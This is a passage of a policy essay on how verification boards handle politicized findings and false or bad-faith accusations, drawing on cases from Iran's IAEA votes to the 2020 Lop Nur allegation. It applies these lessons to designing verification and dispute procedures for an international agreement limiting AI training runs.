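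Eleven days later the Board found Iran in noncompliance. India voted in favour even though it rejected the finding. The Indian Embassy's *Explanation of Vote on Draft Resolution on the Iran Nuclear Issue* (2005) called a finding of noncompliance "not justified" because the resolution itself recorded good progress in correcting the breaches. This was a weak legal argument, since correcting a breach doesn't undo it, and the Board had found Libya in noncompliance a year earlier while commending its cooperation. In another statement, the embassy stressed that India wanted to keep the matter with the IAEA and leave time for talks.

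At a talk in New Delhi in February 2007, Stephen Rademaker, who had been a US assistant secretary of state at the time of the vote, said, "I am the first person to admit that the votes were coerced," according to Varadarajan (2007), in *More on Rademaker, India and Iran*. He meant this vote and India's vote in February 2006 to report Iran to the Security Council. Varadarajan, an Indian journalist who opposed both votes, attended the talk. The US ambassador, David Mulford, disowned the remark, and a former ambassador said the press had misquoted Rademaker. Varadarajan responds that others who were there privately confirmed the quotation and that Rademaker never disputed it. Mulford's denial also carries less weight because, according to the same interview, he had publicly warned in January 2006 that there would be no nuclear agreement unless India voted against Iran.

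The evidence of American pressure is strong, but it is less clear that the pressure decided India's vote. A column in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, based partly on leaked US cables, argues that the merits of the case had little influence on the vote. The vote was also expensive, because Iran made clear the same day that it no longer wanted a $21 billion gas deal with India. However, a September 2005 article from the Carnegie Endowment argued that no Indian government could risk looking subservient to Washington. IDSA's *India and the Iranian Nuclear Standoff* defends the vote by arguing that a nuclear crisis in the Gulf would do unbearable harm to India itself. But IDSA, which hosted Rademaker's talk, gets most of its budget from India's defence ministry.

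India's later conduct gives some support to the view that it had its own reasons for voting against Iran in 2005. In late 2009, more than a year after signing its nuclear agreement with the United States, India supported another resolution on Iran. The Lok Sabha's *Vote in Favour of IAEA* (2009), a written answer in India's lower house of parliament, bases that vote on the Director General's report that Iran had made no progress on the remaining questions. If India had voted against Iran in 2005 only to secure the agreement, it could have gone back to abstaining. But it still valued American goodwill, so the later vote does not settle the question.

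### From interested votes to a worthless finding

Critics of politicized findings often argue that board members vote according to their interests, so the result does not reflect the evidence and the finding therefore deserves no weight.

Members vote according to their interests, but alliances predict their votes less well than you would expect from this argument. Outlook India counted two defections from the NAM in 2005, India and Singapore, but the IAEA (2005) tally shows that three other NAM members, Ecuador, Ghana and Peru, also voted in favour. Russia and China abstained that September but supported reporting Iran five months later. A state may also have an interest in an accurate finding, as Iran's neighbours do in knowing whether it is building a bomb.

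A board's findings may still be reliable when many members ignore the evidence, because partisan votes can cancel out. Suppose 10 of a board's 35 members always support a finding and 10 always oppose it. The other 15 judge independently and are right 70% of the time, and a finding needs 18 votes. This board finds a breach in 95% of cases where one occurred and in 5% of compliant cases. Now suppose 16 members always support a finding and four always oppose it. There are still 20 partisans, but the accuser needs only two more votes, so the board wrongly finds a breach in 96% of compliant cases. An outsider who initially thought a breach was as likely as not should raise that probability to 95% after a finding by the first board, but only to 51% after a finding by the second.

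The balance between partisans depends partly on who has a seat. VCDNP (2026), a research centre in Vienna, notes that governments have argued about seats on the IAEA Board since before the agency existed. Twelve member states cannot serve because they belong to none of the regional groups that share out the seats.

India's vote did not change the result in 2005, when the resolution passed by 22 votes to 1 with 12 abstentions. The United States probably wanted India's support mainly to show that the finding had backing outside the West. So pressure can corrupt a vote without making the finding false.

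No later evidence has overturned any of the Board's findings, and later evidence supported the one against Syria, though Iran still disputes both findings against it. Politics seems to have delayed or prevented findings, as with Iran between 2003 and 2005 and perhaps with South Korea, more often than it has produced false ones. If so, a finding by the Board is fairly good evidence of a breach, but the absence of one is poor evidence of compliance.

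A political finding can also deserve weight because of evidence that existed before the vote. IAEA inspectors had established Iran's undeclared imports and centrifuge tests long before India voted, and outsiders can check their reports because the Board made them public from the beginning of the case. Varadarajan's interviewer compared the Board to a court in which someone has coerced the jury, but a jury decides the facts itself, and here inspectors had established these facts beforehand. The comparison works better as a complaint about fairness, since an accused state is entitled to judges whom nobody has threatened, even if threatened judges would reach the right answer.

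Varadarajan made a more serious objection, that the political climate had affected the secretariat too. He thought no inspector would find it easy to certify that Iran had no hidden activities, however fully it cooperated. If he was right, the technical reports also deserve less trust. The events of 2003 give his objection only limited support, because ElBaradei refused the wording that the Board's most powerful member demanded.

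### The case for a political filter

Findlay would keep politics in the process. He argues that no procedure can handle these cases automatically and that the agency must leave room for diplomatic solutions its founders did not foresee. The Board's restraint in 2003 kept the European arrangement with Iran alive, and the wider access that came with it soon gave inspectors new information. ElBaradei feared that if governments pressed Iran too hard, it would leave the NPT as North Korea had just done. A prompt finding, even if correct, might have left the agency with less information.

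Political control can also keep powerful states inside an agreement. Since 1995, legal panels' rulings at the World Trade Organization (WTO) have taken effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject them. The United States objected to several appeal rulings and blocked the appointment of new appeal judges until the appeals body could no longer hear cases, in December 2019. A government powerful enough to disable a court may do so if it has no other way to influence the results.

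But delay also helps a violator, and the friends of powerful states benefit most from it. Two years of diplomacy over enrichment may be worth the risk, but the 20,000-chip site needs only 14 hours. Governments could keep much of the benefit by applying political judgement to the response and not to the finding. A finding need not end negotiations. After the Board reported Iran in September 2026, Iran's president said the country was willing to accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement, according to the Arms Control Association, though no such agreement has followed.

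### Remedies and what they cost

Barring the accused state from voting removes the most obvious conflict of interest. The Chemical Weapons Convention bars both accuser and accused from a vote to stop a challenge inspection, though no such vote has taken place. The UN Charter requires parties to a dispute to abstain from Security Council votes on settling it peacefully, but permanent members have largely ignored this rule. Even where states obey such a rule, the accused state's allies can vote in its favour, and the accused has less reason to accept a decision it had no part in.

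Publishing the reasons for a finding has smaller drawbacks. The Board's resolution of November 2024, reproduced in The Iran Primer's *IAEA Board Censures Iran Over Nuclear Program*, cites undeclared nuclear material, missing design information and uranium unaccounted for after experiments in 1995–2000. A reader can compare each point with the Director General's reports. Individual members' reasons for their votes are harder to learn. The vote of September 2026 took place behind closed doors, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) relied on anonymous diplomats for the result. India's published explanation exposed the contradiction in its position but did not prevent the vote. Published reasons can also reveal intelligence sources, and a government that has committed itself in public may find it harder to compromise.

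Deadlines make it harder to delay a finding until a convenient moment. The test-ban treaty, which is not yet in force, would give its Executive Council 96 hours to decide on a request for an inspection. That would be too slow for the 20,000-chip site. A shorter deadline might force members to vote before they had seen the inspectors' evidence, and they could abstain as a result. A deadline also has little effect unless the agreement specifies what happens when the board fails to decide.

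A finding could stand by default unless a majority rejects it. The WTO's rule is stricter, because every member must agree to reject a panel ruling, and it prevented losing states from blocking rulings until the appeals body stopped working. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran applied a similar idea to sanctions. If a party complained of serious violations, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, which any permanent member could veto. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions formally returned in September. Russia and China could not stop this, but they refuse to recognise the result. Such a default cannot make powerful states act on a finding, even a correct one, and it makes mistaken findings harder to remove.

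An independent panel can establish the facts before any government votes. The OPCW's attribution team did this when it named Syria's air force as responsible despite Russia's opposition, though the team's critics never accepted its report on Douma. A panel makes it harder for diplomats to dispute the evidence, but it gives them a reason to fight over who sits on it and how it words its reports.

Finally, an agreement can allow a finding to be reviewed when new evidence emerges. The IAEA Board ended its finding against Syria in 2026, after a new government had opened the suspected sites. The International Court of Justice can revise a judgment when a decisive new fact comes to light, but only within ten years, and no state has obtained a revision. The finding against Syria was more than thirteen years old when Assad fell, so a ten-year limit would have excluded everything inspectors learned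 afterwards. Without a limit, an accused state could keep reopening its case. Requiring evidence that was unavailable when the finding was made would discourage this better than a time limit.

### When both judges are suspects

The MIRI draft's Executive Council would initially consist of the United States and China, the two states most able to break the agreement. Alliances would matter less than on a large board because there would be no other members to win over, but it would be easier to trade complaints for concessions. China could, for example, hold back its complaint about an alarm at an American site until the next trade talks, then drop it in exchange for lower tariffs. If both governments had something to hide, they could also agree to ignore each other's breaches, with no third member to object.

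On a two-member Council, excluding the accused from the vote would leave the accuser to decide alone. A deadline without a default outcome would only produce a deadlock sooner. If a panel's findings stood unless a majority of the Council rejected them, neither power could block a finding against itself, because a majority of two is both members. The two could still agree to suppress a finding, which is a reason to have the panel send its report to every party before the Council votes.

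The two governments would then compete to control the panel. Each could name one of the five members, with the other three drawn by lot from a list both had approved before any dispute arose. The WTO's experience suggests that members should also stay in office until replaced, since either power could otherwise disable the panel by refusing to fill vacancies. These rules would not stop a government from withdrawing its inspectors or leaving the agreement after losing a case.

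Neither government is likely to accept such a panel soon, and the technology is not ready either. Harack and colleagues judge that compliance with rules on data-centre computation cannot be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort. Until then, a panel would often have to report insufficient evidence, and each government could interpret that as it liked. The two powers might begin with a panel that published facts without deciding whether they amounted to a breach, while the Council kept control of the response.

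A procedure for reviewing findings would be worth including from the start, because evidence about a training run may appear long after the run. An engineer may leave the company years later, or a new government may open its records, as Syria's did. If the secretariat has kept sealed copies of the site's logs, the panel can check the new evidence against them. The procedure should let the panel reopen a case without the Council's consent, since by then both governments may prefer to leave it closed.

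## Mistaken and bad-faith accusations

New evidence can also show that an accusation was wrong from the start, and sometimes that the accuser knew it. Other accusations remain unresolved for decades because nobody can prove or refute them.

### Error, overstatement and deceit

An accuser makes an honest error when it believes a charge, presents the evidence fairly and turns out to be wrong. It overstates its case when it claims more confidence than the evidence supports, even if the charge is true. It acts in bad faith when it knows the charge is false. A charge is unresolved if nobody has obtained the evidence to settle it, whatever the accuser believed.

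Suppose a government announces that it has "strong evidence" of forbidden training at the 20,000-chip site. It may have an accurate measurement with an innocent explanation, a weak measurement that an official has exaggerated, or no evidence. Other governments usually can't tell which, because they can't see the evidence. They also learn little from the accused state's denial, since guilty and innocent states both deny charges. Internal documents that record the accuser's doubts tend to emerge years later, if ever. Several people may also contribute to one false charge, as when one person forges a document, another passes it on in good faith, and a minister then cites it with more confidence than it deserves.

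### Yellow rain

In a speech in Berlin on 13 September 1981, US Secretary of State Alexander Haig accused the Soviet Union of supplying its allies in Southeast Asia with mycotoxins, which are poisons made by fungi (Tucker 2001, *The “Yellow Rain” Controversy*). Hmong refugees from Laos had described aircraft releasing a yellow substance that made people ill and killed some of them. Some refugees brought leaves with yellow spots, and an American university laboratory reported mycotoxins in a few samples.

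Scientists examined the spots under microscopes and found that they were largely pollen. US officials suggested that the attackers had added pollen to help the poison reach people's lungs. But the grains were hollow, as they are after bees digest them. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues proposed that the spots were the droppings of wild honeybees, which leave the nest in large numbers to defecate in flight. On a trip to Thailand in 1984, they were standing under such a swarm when the droppings fell.

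The bees explain the spots but not the illnesses, which could have come from disease, the fighting or riot-control agents. Other evidence also weakened the charge. British and American military laboratories found no mycotoxins in the samples they analysed, and several witnesses changed or withdrew their accounts when a US government team interviewed them again.

*Yellow Rain* (Robinson, Guillemin and Meselson, 1987) points out that the US administration included the charge in its first report to Congress on Soviet noncompliance in 1984 and was still repeating it in 1987. The paper argues that the story had collapsed, though Meselson was defending his own explanation. The United States has never formally withdrawn the charge, and some researchers still think that attacks of some kind took place. The charge probably began as an honest error, since officials had refugees' testimony and a positive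 laboratory result. It became an overstatement when they kept repeating it after their own laboratories and interviewers had failed to confirm it.

### A tremor near Novaya Zemlya

On 16 August 1997, seismic stations recorded a small tremor near Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic islands where Russia has its nuclear test site. RFE/RL reported that CIA analysts told senior officials it was a nuclear explosion. The US government publicly described a seismic event "with explosive characteristics" and asked Russia for clarification, according to the Arms Control Association. Russia's atomic energy minister, Viktor Mikhailov, called it an ordinary earthquake.

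Seismologists can test such claims by comparing two main kinds of seismic wave. Compressional waves travel faster than shear waves, so the gap between their arrivals shows the distance to the source. Explosions also tend to produce weaker shear waves than earthquakes do. There were no data from ARCESS, a station in northern Norway close enough to record the high frequencies needed for this comparison, so seismologists used records from a station in northern Finland. The gap between arrivals there showed that the tremor had occurred at least 80 km east of the test site. The relative strength of the two kinds of wave also matched earlier earthquakes, not earlier nuclear explosions.

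FAS reported that experts in the United States, Britain, Norway and Canada soon agreed that the event was a small earthquake. The US government took more than two months to rule out a nuclear test, even though the tremor was 130 km from the test site, according to the Arms Control Association's *CIA Says Seismic Event Near Russian Test Site Not a Nuclear Explosion* (1997). In a 4 November statement summarising an outside panel's conclusions, the CIA accepted that the event was not nuclear but left open whether it was an earthquake or some other explosion.

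The original suspicion had some basis. The panel agreed with the CIA that Russia had conducted weapons-related experiments at Novaya Zemlya that same month, so the experiments and the tremor seemed to support the same conclusion. But the analysts mistakenly treated a coincidence as confirmation before they had located the tremor. *Testing the nuclear test-ban treaty* (1997), a commentary in Nature, praises the monitoring systems and criticises the US agencies that used them. *U.S. Officials Acted Hastily In Nuclear Test Accusation*, a Washington Post article, reports that some officials and scientists blamed the slow correction partly on reluctance at the CIA and among policymakers to admit a mistake.

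### Empty tunnels and forged papers

In 1998 American intelligence agencies suspected that North Korea was building a secret reactor or a plutonium plant in tunnels at Kumchang-ri. Either would have violated a 1994 agreement that froze its plutonium programme. Satellites could photograph the digging but not what was inside. North Korea first demanded $300 million for a visit, then agreed in March 1999 to let Americans in. Washington promised more food aid at about the same time, though it denied paying for access. The visitors found a large, unfinished and empty set of tunnels in May. The State Department concluded that the tunnels contained neither a reactor nor a plutonium plant and were poorly suited to either.

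The inspection successfully cleared Kumchang-ri about nine months after the suspicion became public, but it cleared no other site. In 2010 North Korea showed visiting American scientists a uranium enrichment plant that it had secretly built at Yongbyon.

The case against Iraq in 2002 and 2003 combined several kinds of error. Iraq had tried to buy 60,000 strong aluminium tubes. The CIA thought they were for uranium enrichment centrifuges, but centrifuge experts at the US Department of Energy thought the dimensions suited artillery rockets much better. The national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, nevertheless said on television that the tubes were only really suited to nuclear weapons programmes. In March 2003 the IAEA reported finding no evidence that Iraq wanted them for centrifuges. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the invasion, concluded that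 they were most likely for rockets.

Other documents purported to show that Iraq was buying uranium from Niger. The IAEA received copies in February 2003 and soon recognised them as forgeries. One letter, dated 2000, carried the name of a minister who had left office more than ten years earlier. The forger acted in bad faith, but no public evidence shows that the American officials who relied on the story knew the documents were forged. The White House later admitted that the uranium claim should not have been in the president's State of the Union address. Britain maintained that its own claim rested on other intelligence.

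A third source was an Iraqi engineer in Germany, code-named Curveball, who described mobile laboratories for biological weapons. The United States presented his story to the Security Council in February 2003, before CIA officers had questioned him themselves. He admitted in 2011 that he had made it up.

Iraq meanwhile had to prove that it had disarmed, and in December 2002 it submitted a declaration of some 12,000 pages. Iraq had secretly destroyed many of its weapons in 1991 without keeping adequate records, so inspectors could verify the destruction of only part of what it had made. American and British officials took the rest as a sign of hidden stocks, but the Iraq Survey Group found none. On 7 March 2003 ElBaradei had told the Security Council about two important errors in the case against Iraq, the tubes and the forgeries. The governments planning the war did not change their decision,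 and the invasion began thirteen days later.

### The laboratories in Ukraine

In March 2022, shortly after invading Ukraine, Russia claimed to have found a military biological programme in Ukrainian laboratories partly funded by the US Department of Defense. The United States and Ukraine replied that the laboratories worked on public health, with help from a programme set up to secure dangerous material left over from the Soviet Union.

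Russia published lists of pathogens and orders to destroy samples, and cited an American patent for a drone that could release infected insects. This was weak evidence. Biologists, including some in Russia, pointed out that the lists contained strains a public health laboratory would normally keep. Destroying samples as an army approaches is a sensible precaution, and a patent does not show that anyone built the device or sent it to Ukraine. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told the Security Council that the UN was not aware of any biological weapons programme in Ukraine.

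Russia asked for a formal consultative meeting under the Biological Weapons Convention, as Cuba had done in 1997. The convention's members met in Geneva in September 2022 but did not agree on a conclusion. Russia then asked the Security Council to set up a commission of the Council's fifteen members to investigate. The proposal failed on 2 November, with two of the nine votes it needed. Russia and China voted for it, the United States, Britain and France voted against it, and all ten elected members abstained.

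Russia probably knew that the charge was false or did not care whether it was true, but outsiders have no direct evidence of what its officials believed. The Western governments had a good reason to oppose the commission, because Russia, the accuser, would also have been one of the investigators. Their votes still let Russia claim that they were hiding something. An independent team could have deprived Russia of that argument, but the convention did not provide one.

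### Lop Nur, June 2020

In February 2026 the United States accused China of conducting a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 at Lop Nur, its test site in Xinjiang. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) describes this as the first direct American charge that China had violated its obligations as a signatory of the test-ban treaty. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state who made the accusation, said China hid the test by decoupling, or exploding the device in a large underground cavity that muffles the shock.

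The test-ban organisation responded twice. On 6 February its head, Robert Floyd, said that its sensors had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test explosion on the day of the alleged test (quoted in Rodgers and Bermudez, *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*). Its second statement, on 17 February, reported two very small seismic events, twelve seconds apart, at the time the United States had given (CTBTO, 2026). Their estimated positions are almost 60 km apart, though signals this weak are hard to locate. The network can identify explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and both events were far below that level, so the organisation could not tell what had caused them. The two statements are compatible, but someone who read only the first might have thought the organisation had cleared China, while the second could look like support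 for the American charge.

Decoupling makes small tests even harder to identify. According to a 2012 US National Academies report cited by Liang, it can reduce an explosion's apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40 in rock, and the largest reduction recorded in salt is a factor of 70. At those factors, a 300-ton explosion would look like one of 7.5 to 15 tons in rock, or about 4 tons in salt. Rodgers and Bermudez consider Lop Nur geologically suitable for decoupling because of its salt lake, but Liang notes that China's earlier tests there took place in granite and other rock.

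Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said there was "very little possibility that it is anything other than an explosion", according to NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026). Ben Dando, a seismologist at the Norwegian monitoring foundation NORSAR, told NPR that the mixture of seismic waves was consistent with an explosion, but that the signal was weak and came from a single station, so the event could still have been natural.

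Even if the suspected Chinese test was an explosion, it may not have been nuclear. The US government set off chemical explosives underground on 30 September 2026 to improve its ability to detect low-yield nuclear tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026). Radioactive particles or gases would distinguish a nuclear explosion from a chemical one, but JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026) notes that nobody had announced finding any. The Japanese institute could not see why the US government was so confident on seismic evidence alone.

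Independent researchers also looked for evidence. Rodgers and Bermudez compared satellite images of one tunnel area taken in March 2020 and three days after the alleged test. They saw no significant change, but China could have used another part of the site. In *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, Kitov (2026) reprocessed three days of the network's records with a more sensitive method that searches for signals resembling those of earlier nearby events. He found 30 events in the region, only one of which was in the organisation's reviewed bulletin. Two-thirds fell within the same nine hours of the day, which suggested mining and other industrial work. Analysts have yet to check his results. If they are right, small blasts are common in the region, although Yeaw said that the signal from Lop Nur did not fit mining.

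The absence of a signal at other stations can also help, but only if those stations should have recorded one. *Expert-Guided Class-Conditional Goodness-of-Fit Scores for Interpretable Classification with Informative Missingness* (2026) explains that analysts of the test-ban network treat such an absence as a sign of a false event. Most stations record nothing from a very weak event, so counting the stations without a signal would not settle the dispute over Lop Nur.

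China called the charge groundless and a pretext for the United States to resume its own tests, which President Trump had announced in October 2025. The timing is a reason for outsiders to examine the charge carefully, but it does not make the charge false. *Key Issues for the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (Mukhatzhanova and Alvira, 2026) notes that China said nothing about the seismic events themselves. It could have released records from its own stations. PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* adds that the State Department complained in 2020 that China had blocked the test-ban organisation's access to its seismic sensors.

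On the public evidence, the United States overstated its case. The charge remains unresolved and may still be true, since the United States may have classified evidence. The treaty's on-site inspections cannot begin until the treaty enters into force, and evidence from 2020 has had years to fade. By October 2026, American and Chinese officials had informally discussed visiting each other's nuclear laboratories, and the United States was open to discussing visits to test sites too, according to Scripps News' *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*. Visits would probably reveal little about 2020 but could make the next accusation easier to check.

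### What corrected the errors

The table compares how people tested each charge and whether the accuser withdrew it.

| Charge | What tested it | Time from public charge to answer | Did the accuser withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow rain | Microscopes, rival laboratories, new interviews | Several years | No |
| Novaya Zemlya | Seismic records from several countries | Weeks for outside experts, over two months for the US government | Yes, as to a nuclear test |
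| Kumchang-ri | A visit to the tunnels | About nine months | Yes |
| Aluminium tubes | Rocket and centrifuge experts, IAEA inspectors | About six months | Only after the invasion |
| Niger uranium | Examination of the papers by the IAEA | About a month after it received copies | The United States did, Britain did not |
| Ukrainian laboratories | Debate between governments | None yet | No |
| Lop Nur | Distant sensors, satellite images | None yet | No |

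Seismologists corrected the 1997 error quickly because they could study the records without permission from Washington or Moscow. Nobody outside North Korea had useful data on Kumchang-ri, so the question could not be settled until outsiders gained access. Publishing evidence also worked better than passing it between friendly governments, since the Niger papers were discredited once people with no reason to believe them read them carefully.

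Experts who disagree with an accusation are less useful if officials can ignore them. The Department of Energy's specialists were probably right about Iraq's aluminium tubes before the public debate began, but they worked for the accusing government, and most of the public never heard their objections. An agreement should let such experts submit their reasons directly to the secretariat. This might expose some intelligence, but in Iraq's case it would have made it much harder for officials to present the tubes as clear evidence of a bomb programme.

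### Protecting the accused without silencing accusers

A right of reply is the easiest protection to grant, but it achieves little on its own. Russia's denial in 1997 was correct and did not end the suspicion. The accused state needs to know the time, place and nature of the alleged breach to answer with evidence. If the accuser cannot reveal these without exposing a spy, the secretariat could ask the accused state for records covering a longer period and check the relevant hours itself.

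Disclosing the evidence to the accused can expose forgeries, but it can also expose sources. The secretariat could therefore examine the evidence first and give the accused its contents without revealing who supplied it. Even this would be dangerous if only four people had seen a document, because its contents could identify the source. The accuser should then be able to withdraw the document, in which case the board could not rely on it.

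Penalties for failed accusations deter honest reports most strongly. Let q be the accuser's probability that the charge is right, B the benefit of exposing a real breach, and F the penalty if inspectors find nothing. If inspectors always find a real breach, an accuser who weighs only these costs will report when qB > (1 − q)F, or

q > F/(B + F).

If the penalty for a failed accusation is as large as the benefit of a successful one, accusing is worthwhile only above 50% confidence, so an accuser who is 40% sure will stay silent. Yet the earlier argument about costs suggested that a 40% chance of forbidden training could easily justify an inspection. If the penalty instead applies only to deliberate falsehoods, and the board wrongly punishes one in fifty honest accusers whose charges fail, the threshold drops to about 2%.

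An agreement could fine states that make accusations in bad faith, much as the Chemical Weapons Convention allows a state to be charged for an abusive inspection request. But intent is hard to prove, so most states that lied would escape the fine, and a large state could treat it as a minor expense. Publishing each accuser's record might have more effect, because a government whose last three accusations were refuted would struggle to win support for a fourth. The record should distinguish refuted accusations from unresolved ones, or governments would avoid reporting breaches that are hard to prove.

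Honest accusers may delay a public correction because it embarrasses them. An agreement should therefore let the secretariat publish a correction without the accuser's consent, and should set a deadline for publishing it and sending it to everyone who received the charge. It should also bar parties from citing a refuted charge in official proceedings unless they have new evidence. No rule could stop a government from repeating the charge in speeches. If the formal procedure became much more demanding than making a speech, governments would make most of their accusations outside it.

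### Accusations about AI training

A false alarm at the 20,000-chip site could develop much as the 1997 case did. Suppose the power meter triggers an alarm in the same week that the operator installs faster connections between its chips. Both observations are consistent with training, but the operator may have ordered the connections a year earlier to serve larger models. Analysts should ask how often compliant sites install such equipment before they treat it as confirming the alarm.

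Outside experts would have more trouble correcting this error than seismologists had, because no sensor in a neighbouring country can record what a data centre computes. The best data would come from meters inside the accused state. The secretariat should keep the original readings and let experts from both sides analyse them, alongside a neutral group if possible. Once they find an innocent cause, the secretariat should close the case publicly and record the cause, so that the same workload does not lead to another accusation.

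A whistleblower's report may be honest and still wrong. An engineer might see thousands of chips running the calculations used in training without knowing that they belong to a test that never updates a model. A rival might also pay someone to invent a report. Suppose insiders report 30% of violating sites and, by honest mistake, 1% of compliant ones. A report is then 30 times as likely at a violating site as at a compliant one. If a rival also plants false reports at 5% of sites of either kind, reports come from about 34% of violating sites and 6% of compliant ones, and the ratio falls below 6. If one site in a hundred is in violation, a report raises the probability of a breach to about 23% when nobody plants reports, but only to about 5% when the rival does.

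Scher and colleagues would use whistleblowers to find chips and verify limits on research, so their agreement would be exposed to mistaken and bad-faith accusations. The secretariat should question witnesses itself and look for details it can check independently. The CIA failed to question the informant Curveball itself before the Iraq War. Witnesses who were honestly mistaken should be protected from dismissal and prosecution. The secretariat should remove this protection only when it has strong evidence that a witness lied, since an accused company will often call a damaging report malicious.

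An accuser could fabricate a log of a training run, and an operator could fabricate a log of harmless work. Investigators should check either log against data that its author could not have altered. For example, a 14-hour run on all 20,000 chips would use roughly 280 megawatt-hours if the site draws 20 megawatts. If the secretariat's meter recorded much less, the accuser's log is false or describes another site. A matching total would prove little, because a site busy serving users might use nearly as much. The rise and fall of power over the 14 hours would be harder to forge, at least for someone who had never seen the meter's record.

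Depositing cryptographic fingerprints of the operator's logs with the secretariat every hour would expose later changes but not entries that were false from the start. If the accuser's log has no matching fingerprint, it may be a forgery, or the operator may have kept a second set of records. The secretariat would still need to check the hardware or re-run some of the work.

The most difficult case is a developer that could clear itself only by revealing its code, training data or customers' messages. Scher and colleagues accept that verification could leak sensitive information. The MIRI draft increases this risk by requiring that both the United States and China see all the evidence. China might consider it worthwhile to accuse an American developer in bad faith, even if it lost the case, because it could learn the developer's methods from the evidence. The United States could do the same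 to a Chinese developer.

The draft should exempt evidence submitted in a developer's defence from this rule. The neutral data centre that Harack and colleagues propose could then test the logs and give both governments only the result. Until such a centre is working, a small group of experts acceptable to both governments could examine the material at the developer's own site and also report only the result. Both governments would have to trust a result they could not reproduce, which the draft was designed to avoid. If the developer refuses every workable check, the board may count the refusal against it. If the developer offers a workable check and the accuser rejects it, the board should record the charge as unresolved and state that the accuser rejected the check.
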